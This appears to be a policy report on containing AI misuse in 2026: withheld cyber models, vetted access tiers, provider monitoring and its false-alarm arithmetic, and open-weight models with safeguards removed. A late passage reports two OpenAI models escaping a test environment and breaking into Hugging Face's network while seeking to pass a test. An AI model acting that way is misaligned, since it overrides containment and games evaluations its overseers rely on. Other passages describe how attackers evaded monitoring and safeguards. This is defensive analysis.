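Anthropic then tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from a model anyone can download. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's complaint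 was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

The order was also legally unusual. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology and had long advised that using software over the internet was not an export. The department relied partly on a rule about technology that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this worry a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in every country. One customer with employees in Canada sued. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July a senior official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not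 need to.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

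In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express (2026). Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that advance dangerous capabilities, and computing power to test them. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

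OpenAI faced similar pressure and, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like the idea of the government picking customers. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The objection is partly practical, because a hospital or power company can't plan its defences around a model that an official may take away without notice.

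The order did little to lengthen the lead. It lasted less than three weeks, and no other developer had to stop work. It also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders it was meant for, and when the controls ended, Anthropic was still trying to restore access for its international partners. The promises of early testing may be more useful than the shutdown, because testing could help officials find weak safeguards before a release.

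### Vetting users instead of closing the model

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI took a different approach from Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what a model can do towards checking who uses it. OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to a less restricted model once they proved their identity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the aim as "democratizing AI-powered defense".

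The two companies' policies have since become more alike.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Eleven partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Verified users, with thousands planned |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing members |
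| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | A group of trusted customers |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and other models | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers in OpenAI's most permissive tier |

Anthropic first gave access to a short list of institutions and later let any security professional apply. OpenAI began with broad access but now keeps its strongest hacking model for a few customers. Its Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red lets users build attacks and test them on systems they have permission to attack.

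The access tiers greatly affect what a user can do. On a test of attacking software remotely, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, a step above the "High" it gave GPT-5.6 Cyber. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI opened the older model to every Daybreak Red customer on the day it launched the new one. This is a sensible way to widen access, because an older model becomes less dangerous to share as rivals reach its level and defenders fix the flaws it can find.

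A developer of open-weight models can also withhold a model temporarily by delaying the release of its weights. Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot ran Kimi K3 as an online service before publishing it. During the delay, the developer can give vetted defenders early access, as OpenAI and Anthropic can. But the delay must end if the model is to be open-weight. OpenAI can open GPT-6 Cyber to one group at a time and stop if something goes wrong. Because Z.AI cannot widen access to the weights in stages, the length of its delay and what defenders do in the meantime matter more.

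### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's members found flaws much faster than developers could repair them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 percent. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 confirmed fixes out of 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity.

The security writer Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not publish the details. This is partly because many of the reports were only weeks old, and by convention a developer has about 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. Publishing the details earlier would also have helped attackers. But Schneier's doubts about the pace have some support, since Anthropic itself says that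 several maintainers were short of capacity and that some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. A longer lead would therefore have helped maintainers, as would more people to write the fixes.

Well-staffed companies did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find two versions earlier. Yet in November OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Firefox engineer who says that several generations of leading models had already helped secure the browser.

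This suggests that defence has no natural end, because each stronger model finds flaws that earlier ones missed. But defenders only need to repair the flaws that attackers' models can find, before the attackers get to them. If attackers have a model about as good as GPT-5.5, a company that has repaired everything Mythos Preview found is probably much safer, even if GPT-6 Cyber would find more. The restricted model has to stay ahead of the attackers' model, and defenders have to repeat the search whenever the attackers' model improves.

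Such searches are cheap for the company that owns the model. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They needed these attacks to confirm which flaws were dangerous. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) gives the cost as $1.2 million. A government or a large criminal group could afford that if it had an equally good model.

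### Who was left out

Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion in June. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing covered at most about one in a thousand of them.

That understates its reach, because many members make software that other people use. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a school outside Glasswing gets the fix with its next update. Anthropic chose members on this basis, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The benefit is smaller for organisations that run old equipment or install updates late. It is also smaller for those that write their own software, such as a small hospital with its own booking system, because nobody in Glasswing was searching that software for flaws.

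Restrictions also frustrate some of the defenders they are meant to help. In August, many of them were getting frequent refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By November, some security researchers were saying that the limits on Daybreak Blue left them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They have a point when they build an attack to check whether a flaw is real, since GPT-6 Astra may refuse and a modified GLM-5.3 would not. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, but then the restricted model has given them no advantage over attackers.

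### Why one developer's restraint runs out

Withholding a model may slow followers a little, because they need its answers to distil it. For the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out, rivals without access to Mythos Preview couldn't train on its answers. This may partly explain why no open-weight model had matched its hacking skills by October. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, which may also explain the delay, and the public evidence isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

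Everything else depends on other developers. A capability becomes widely available when any one of them releases it without effective safeguards, so

date of wide availability = earliest unguarded release by any developer.

If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview closed for ten years, defenders would have gained time only until someone else released a similar model. The chance that everyone holds back falls quickly as more companies reach the same level. Suppose each company has an 80 percent chance of withholding a dangerous model for a year, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them withhold it is 64 percent with two companies, 33 percent with five, and 11 percent with ten.

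Real companies don't decide independently. Anthropic's example may have made it easier for OpenAI to restrict its own models, and the same government was pressuring both. That pressure doesn't reach Z.AI or Moonshot in the same way, and both have built their business on publishing weights. Once either publishes a model that can hack as well as Mythos Preview, vetting at Anthropic and OpenAI will only keep attackers from using whatever further abilities those companies' newer models have.

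## What monitoring by model providers catches

Anthropic and OpenAI vet the users of their strongest hacking models but offer most of their other models to the general public. To stop misuse of those models, they have to find it among a huge amount of ordinary traffic. Since early 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the misuse it finds. Google published a report on distillation in 2026. The most detailed recent report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one distillation campaign, all the misuse it describes involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos.

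These reports are good evidence that providers catch some serious criminals and government spies, but it is much harder to tell from them how many the providers miss.

### From a flagged request to a ban

Monitoring starts with classifiers that check requests and answers. A biology classifier might block a request for help making a known virus more contagious. Anthropic also uses YARA rules, which are search patterns that security teams normally use to recognise malicious software.

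A single request rarely proves much, so the provider also looks at the account. The provider can see where the user logs in from, how fast requests arrive, and whether the account shares network connections with accounts it has banned. In one case, a French advertising agency was using Claude to fill about 70 seemingly independent news websites with slanted political stories. Anthropic connected the sites to a single account because they all ran on the same infrastructure.

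Human investigators then read the activity and work out what the user was doing. They often start from an automated alert, but Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as other sources of leads. For example, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a user in the Central African Republic who was producing Russian propaganda for a local radio station.

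If the investigators confirm misuse, the provider bans the accounts, tries to identify the people behind them, and improves its classifiers. It may then warn victims, governments and other AI companies.

A case from May 2026 shows the strengths and limits of this process. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the platform's operator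 was back within days. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases.

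A person chose each target. The group's own software then passed a series of small technical tasks to many copies of Claude, which mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way in, while the person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

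Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team studying dangerous capabilities, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2025 how the company had responded. Anthropic caught the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, when an automated system raised an alert and people began to investigate. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared technical evidence with other AI companies. The group may therefore have kept some of its accounts for up to 24 days after the first confirmed attack.

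A congressman asked Graham why detection had taken two weeks. Graham replied that the attackers had disguised their location, deceived the model about their purpose, and divided the work into parts that looked harmless on their own. They were eventually detected because the activity went on for so long. At its busiest, the group's software sustained several operations a second, which no human hacker could do. But speed alone is weak evidence of misuse, because plenty of legitimate software uses Claude just as intensively.

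Anthropic could see that one group was attacking many organisations at once, what its operators had asked Claude to do, and how Claude had ranked the stolen data by its value to a spy. Each victim saw only what happened on its own network, where the intruders mostly used standard tools that legitimate security testers also use.

But Anthropic saw little of what happened afterwards. It found evidence that the group had handed its access to some networks to other teams. Banning the Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the networks, so the warnings to victims may have been more useful than the bans.

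CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports several doubts from outside experts about Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that defenders can search for in their own records. He added that existing tools detect the techniques the group used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these traces, other organisations couldn't tell whether the group had attacked them too.

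Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared the traces privately with organisations it has agreements with. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 report lists network addresses and web domains from several operations.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Some coverage exaggerated the campaign further. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said that the group targeted about 30.

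These are good reasons to doubt how new and autonomous the campaign was, but not to doubt that it happened. The link to China is harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic hasn't published the technical evidence it cites. Anthropic also cites the choice of targets and the operators' schedule, which followed Chinese office hours and holidays.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, an American model whose provider was likely to notice. She suspects they wanted to be seen. Whether or not she is right, a group that wants to stay hidden has good reason to avoid Claude, so the campaigns Anthropic catches may not be typical.

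Some later attackers got further than GTG-1002 before Anthropic stopped them.

| Operation | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | Break-ins at a handful |
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 | Email taken from at least eight |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group | About 50 | Break-ins at two companies; citizens' records taken from a government agency |
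| GTG-50029, one French-speaking activist | 42 | Break-ins at 14 or more |

In all four cases, monitoring came too late to prevent the first break-ins. It may have prevented later ones, but nobody can measure how many.

### Why most alarms are false

A provider's detector has the same problem as the software in Bostrom's surveillance scheme: dangerous people are so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 misuse its models. A detector catches 90 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It produces

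true alarms = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

false alarms = 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000.

Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged users have done anything wrong. If the provider banned every flagged user, it would ban 111 innocent people for each misuser.

Catching more misusers hardly raises the share of flagged users who are misusers, which would be only 1 percent even if the detector caught all 1,000. Lowering the false alarm rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.01 percent, there would be about 10,000 false alarms, and 8 percent of flagged users would be misusers. That rate is difficult to achieve because security testers and attackers often ask the same questions.

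Providers can instead review the alarms in stages. Suppose a second automated check of each flagged account's history sends investigators 90 percent of the misusers but only 1 percent of the innocent users. The investigators read these cases and ban 95 percent of the misusers who reach them and, by mistake, 1 percent of the innocent users who do.

| | Misusers left | Innocent users left | Share who are misusers |
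|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the account check | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| After human review | 770 | 10 | 99% |

If each human review takes two hours, investigating every alarm from the detector would keep about 112 people busy for a year. After the account check, two people could review the remaining alarms in the same time. But each stage also misses some misusers. In this example, the detector flags 900 misusers, but the provider bans only 770 of them.

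The account check is useful only if it uses information the detector doesn't. A second program that reads the same request and looks for the same signs tends to make the same mistakes. An account's history is often more informative, because it can distinguish a student who asks one alarming question about toxins for an essay from someone who has spent six weeks asking how to produce them.

Most users may be innocent even in a group chosen for looking suspicious. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it regards as adversaries and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

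### The cost in privacy and access

Careful review means strangers read people's conversations. In the example, investigators would read the conversations of about 1,000 innocent users, some of which might contain medical details or unpublished research. The provider would also have to store everyone's conversations for a while, because it can't know in advance which ones an investigator will need.

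Even a careful reading sometimes doesn't reveal whether a user means harm. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, including some from animal venoms. They presented the work largely as a search for medicines such as painkillers, but similar methods could produce poisons. The biology classifier let most of it through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably recognise intent in such technical work, and that advanced help with biology can be offered safely only to vetted users.

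Vetting also leaves fewer alarms to review. Suppose the provider limits a dangerous function to 200,000 people who have proved who they are and why they need it. If 20 misusers pass the vetting, the same detector gives 18 true alarms and 200 false ones. Only 8 percent of the alarms are correct, but one investigator could review them all in about 11 weeks. The other 980 misusers still have accounts but can't use the dangerous function.

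Vetting most hurts people who can't easily prove a professional need, such as students, hobbyists and volunteers who maintain free software. Anthropic spares most users by asking for proof of identity only when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access, and it bans accounts that fail the check. But an innocent person whom the system flags has to hand over identity documents or lose the account.

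Identity checks also fail if someone steals a genuine customer's access. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. To Anthropic, the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. A provider therefore has to keep monitoring customers after vetting them.

### What a single provider cannot see

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups OpenAI bans increasingly use several AI models, so each provider sees only part of what they do. For example, a Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for another company's video generator. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title adds that such groups seldom use only one platform and usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

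A network of dating apps shows how little of an operation one provider may see. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 real ones. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users for messages. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps convincing, and an image model produced profile pictures.

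Any single conversation with Claude looked like ordinary role-play, which many legitimate apps offer. Nothing in it showed that the user was paying and believed the other person was real. The companies behind the other models had even less reason for suspicion. Anthropic shared what it had found with them, and also informed Apple and Google, which run app stores.

Parts of a harmful project can look harmless even when one provider handles all of it. One user asked Claude to find suppliers and help with price requests and tender documents, as any purchasing department might. Anthropic found that the goods were going to Russian government and defence customers, in breach of European trade controls. It could tell this because the user had also given Claude internal briefings that described the plan. Without them, little would have distinguished the user from an ordinary trader.

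Anthropic can often see a propaganda campaign while its organizers are still planning it, before any social media company could. But Anthropic has to rely on public research and other companies' data to learn whether anyone read the propaganda.

Information sharing can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic has agreements to exchange evidence of threats with other leading AI companies. Graham told the U.S. House of Representatives that AI companies and the government need stronger channels for this, like those that already exist for critical infrastructure. Network addresses and similar traces are fairly easy to share. Other companies could learn more from conversations, but these contain private information about customers and the people they write about.

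Sharing warnings about misuse works only if the other companies act on them. The operator of the chikungunya platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's warning achieves little unless that competitor tightens its own safeguards.

Some customers' contracts also limit what a provider can see. Under a zero data retention agreement, which suits a law firm or hospital with confidential records, the provider doesn't keep the customer's requests or the answers. A classifier could still check each request as it arrives, but an investigator can't go back and read what the customer did over the past month. After Anthropic banned the operator of the chikungunya platform, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with such terms. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer advanced biology help safely, so customers who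 want that help may have to accept less privacy.

AI companies may scrutinise internal use less than public use. Anthropic's September report covers misuse by outsiders, but employees and contractors may work with more capable models before the safeguards are finished. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on about 30 other AI companies. Anthropic says every attempt failed. If one had succeeded through a contractor's account, the intruder might have looked like an authorised tester.

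### Why the catches do not give a detection rate

For a single provider,

detection rate = misusers caught ÷ (misusers caught + misusers missed).

Providers can count only the misuse they catch, so they don't know what share they miss. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its detection rate was 90 percent if it missed another 92 accounts, but 10 percent if it missed about 7,500. A rise in bans the following year wouldn't show that detection had improved, because it could also result from more misuse or more customers.

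The published case studies show what kinds of misuse occur, but they are even less suitable for estimating rates. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical of misuse on its platform.

A provider could measure its detection rate by hiring people to imitate misuse on ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring team. If the team caught 70 of 100 tests, the detection rate for that kind of misuse would probably lie between 60 and 78 percent. The result would apply only to misuse that the testers thought of and could imitate well, so a team that catches every amateur fraudster might still miss a well-funded intelligence service.

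Outside auditors could look for misusers the provider missed by checking accounts it had not flagged. In the earlier example, the detector missed 100 misusers among 100 million users, so auditors who picked accounts at random would have to read a million, on average, to find one. They would do better to concentrate on accounts that nearly triggered an alarm and include a smaller random sample of the rest. They would still need access to private conversations and enough expertise to recognise misuse that the provider's staff had overlooked.

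Evidence from victims would test the monitoring against real attackers. Suppose the police and security companies trace 50 attacks to one provider's models. If the provider had already caught 10 of those attacks, its detection rate for such attacks would be about 20 percent. If it had caught 200 attacks in total, its models had probably been used in about 1,000.

This method assumes that the attacks victims notice are no easier for the provider to detect than other attacks. But victims and providers are both more likely to notice a clumsy attacker, so the true rate would probably be lower than 20 percent.

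Some of the evidence needed to assess providers' monitoring already exists. In July 2026, Microsoft reported a method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, and Anthropic also found the Russian group GTG-20006 using that method. But investigators can seldom tell from an intrusion which AI model, if any, the attacker used. They may find out only if they obtain the attacker's files, or if the provider searches its records for the traces they found. The provider can't do that search if it has deleted the records.

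## What happens when misuse moves outside the monitored services

A provider that caught all misuse on its own service would still miss misuse on other services and on models that people download and run themselves. How much this matters depends on how many misuse attempts pass through monitored services and how much harm a single missed attempt can do.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose that a share *c* of misuse attempts passes through monitored systems, and that monitors stop a share *d* of those. The share that gets through is

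1 − cd.

In the earlier example of shops selling alcohol, c was 0.8 and d was 0.9, so 28 percent got through. That would be a useful result against fraud, but for an attack that could kill millions, the chance that at least one attempt gets through matters more. With *n* independent attempts, it is

1 − (cd)ⁿ.

| Coverage | Detection | Share that gets through | Chance that at least one of ten gets through |
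|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 28% | 96% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 89% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 99% | 99% | 2% | 18% |

Perfect detection on the monitored services hardly lowers the last figure if a fifth of the attempts happen elsewhere. Even with coverage and detection both at 99 percent, the chance of missing at least one attempt is nearly one in five. Results like this led Bostrom to conclude that only near-complete monitoring would be enough. An attempt that gets past the monitors can still fail for other reasons, so the chance of a catastrophe is lower than the chance of a miss.

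The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. That may be roughly true of ten strangers in different countries, but ten people who have read the same forum post about a gap in the monitoring would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, either all ten get through or none do, and the chance that any do falls to 28 percent. A single attacker who tries ten times doesn't fit the formula either, because he may give up after his first ban or learn from each refusal until he finds a way round the monitoring.

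### When blocked users can go elsewhere

Someone whom a monitored service has stopped may also try again on an unmonitored one. If a share *s* of the people stopped get what they need that way, the total share that gets through becomes

1 − cd(1 − s).

If monitoring covers 80 percent of the people attempting misuse and detects 90 percent of those it covers, it catches 72 percent of them. The share who eventually succeed is 28 percent if none of those caught succeed elsewhere, 64 percent if half do, and 100 percent if all do.

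The value of s depends on what the unmonitored models can do. While open-weight models are too weak for a task, a user blocked from a closed model can't complete it with an open-weight one either, so monitoring the closed models works well. Once an open-weight model is good enough, a blocked user loses little by switching. Some people will then start with the open-weight model, which also lowers c. Open-weight models catch up in hacking within about four to seven months, so a provider's monitoring has most of its effect on a given hacking skill during those months.

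For some tasks, a user may already lose very little by switching. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn flaws into attacks, it trailed both.

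### Misuse that needs only a small model

Many kinds of misuse don't require a frontier model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity action plan* acknowledges that malicious groups can do real harm with "capable mid-tier systems". In *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri of RAND, a research organisation, estimates how little computing power some campaigns would need. He defines low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run on cheap hardware. Using data on more than 5,000 open models, he found that the model size needed to reach a particular test score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

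Puri based his estimates on four kinds of real misuse.

| Campaign | Real case | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about Brexit | About 65,000 posts in two weeks |
| Voice cloning | Phone scams that imitate someone the victim knows | A live conversation, with each reply ready in a second or two |
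| Fake nude images | DeepNude, an app released in 2019 | About 100,000 images |

Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and speech, measured the computing power each piece took on an older Nvidia chip, the V100, and varied the amounts in many simulations. One V100 or a high-end Apple desktop could handle most of the range of estimates for every campaign. Ten V100s would provide more computing power than even the highest estimates, which Puri multiplied by ten to allow for tasks he left out. He says such a system costs thousands of dollars on eBay.

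These results show that a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop the campaigns, but they don't show that the campaigns would work. The phishing estimate assumes the attacker already controls the company email accounts he writes from. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proven that models this small are good enough, though he cites suggestive evidence. In one study, people recognised fake photographs of faces only about 60 percent of the time, and in another, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

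Rules that apply only to large models would miss this kind of misuse. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the threshold.

Limiting the computing power people can use wouldn't work well either, because ordinary work needs so much of it. Puri reports that each of five legitimate uses he examined takes more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. That seems too strong, because writing 10,000 phishing emails of 300 tokens each with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, while Puri's figure for a day of screening emails at a 1,000-person company is at most 10¹⁵. But predicting the shapes of 559 proteins,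 his example of a biology experiment, takes at least 10¹⁷. A limit strict enough to prevent the phishing campaign would therefore prevent the experiment too.

### Safeguards on open-weight models

Developers can train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but tests of GLM-5.2 show that this gives uneven protection. CAISI gave the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking. It refused most, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get round its safeguards. But it never refused when CAISI set it ten long tasks that involved building working attacks, without stating a malicious purpose.

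The nonprofit SaferAI got a worse result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and sensitive biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The two evaluations probably differ because the testers worded their requests differently. If so, GLM-5.2 refuses openly criminal requests but accepts the same work when it is presented as a technical exercise, which is how a competent attacker would present it. AISI also overcame the few refusals by another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, simply by repeating the requests.

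These tests understate the problem, because the testers left the models' training intact. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals or download a version with them already removed. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested models on unsafe requests about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. Unmodified models complied with 19 percent of the requests and modified ones with 74 percent. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times larger.

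Modified models are easy to find. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, 25 of which had over a million downloads each. Most of those downloads may be harmless. The count includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model with 19 million downloads that developers adapt for all kinds of products. But the study also found that people had used uncensored models to produce malicious code and sexual material involving children.

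Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of methods that got past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for almost any request. But xAI and Google can block those methods for all their users, while Z.AI can't fix copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

### What defenders gain from open models

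Defenders can also use models without strict safeguards, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 after an AI system broke into its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the passwords and other credentials in the records inside the company.

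The attacker turned out to be two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for a way to pass the test (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Monitoring ordinary customers would not have covered this attack, even though it came from a closed developer's own models.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said that the safeguards had "impaired defensive security". Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes his argument that there is no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models do without refusing. He has a point about tasks that open-weight models do equally well, because attackers can switch to those models while honest customers still face refusals, but his argument fails for tasks that only closed models can do. Hugging Face says that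 the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. The incident supports Delangue on one kind of work, analysing the records, which GLM-5.2 did well enough. It doesn't show that developers should publish the weights of models that are much better at building attacks. Vetted access to a closed model could have solved the refusals, but the company would still have had to send its credentials to a provider.

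### Whether attackers are moving

Some evidence suggests that attackers continue elsewhere when a monitored service refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found matching hashtags and cartoons online, although hardly anyone had responded to them.

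The same user claimed that Chinese police teams had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and its report doesn't show which model, if any, helped plan the campaign against Takaichi. OpenAI only learned that its refusal hadn't stopped the campaign because the user came back for help with editing.

The Russian propaganda network CopyCop is a better example of a group running its own models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the network very likely uses modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 to write articles for its fake news sites. CopyCop set up more than 300 of these sites in 2025. Its presumed operator, John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, complained that Western models had a Western bias. Russian military intelligence reportedly paid for his servers.

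The move probably lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles. Several included stray model output, such as requests for clarification or statements that it couldn't visit websites. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions. But these were small models from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

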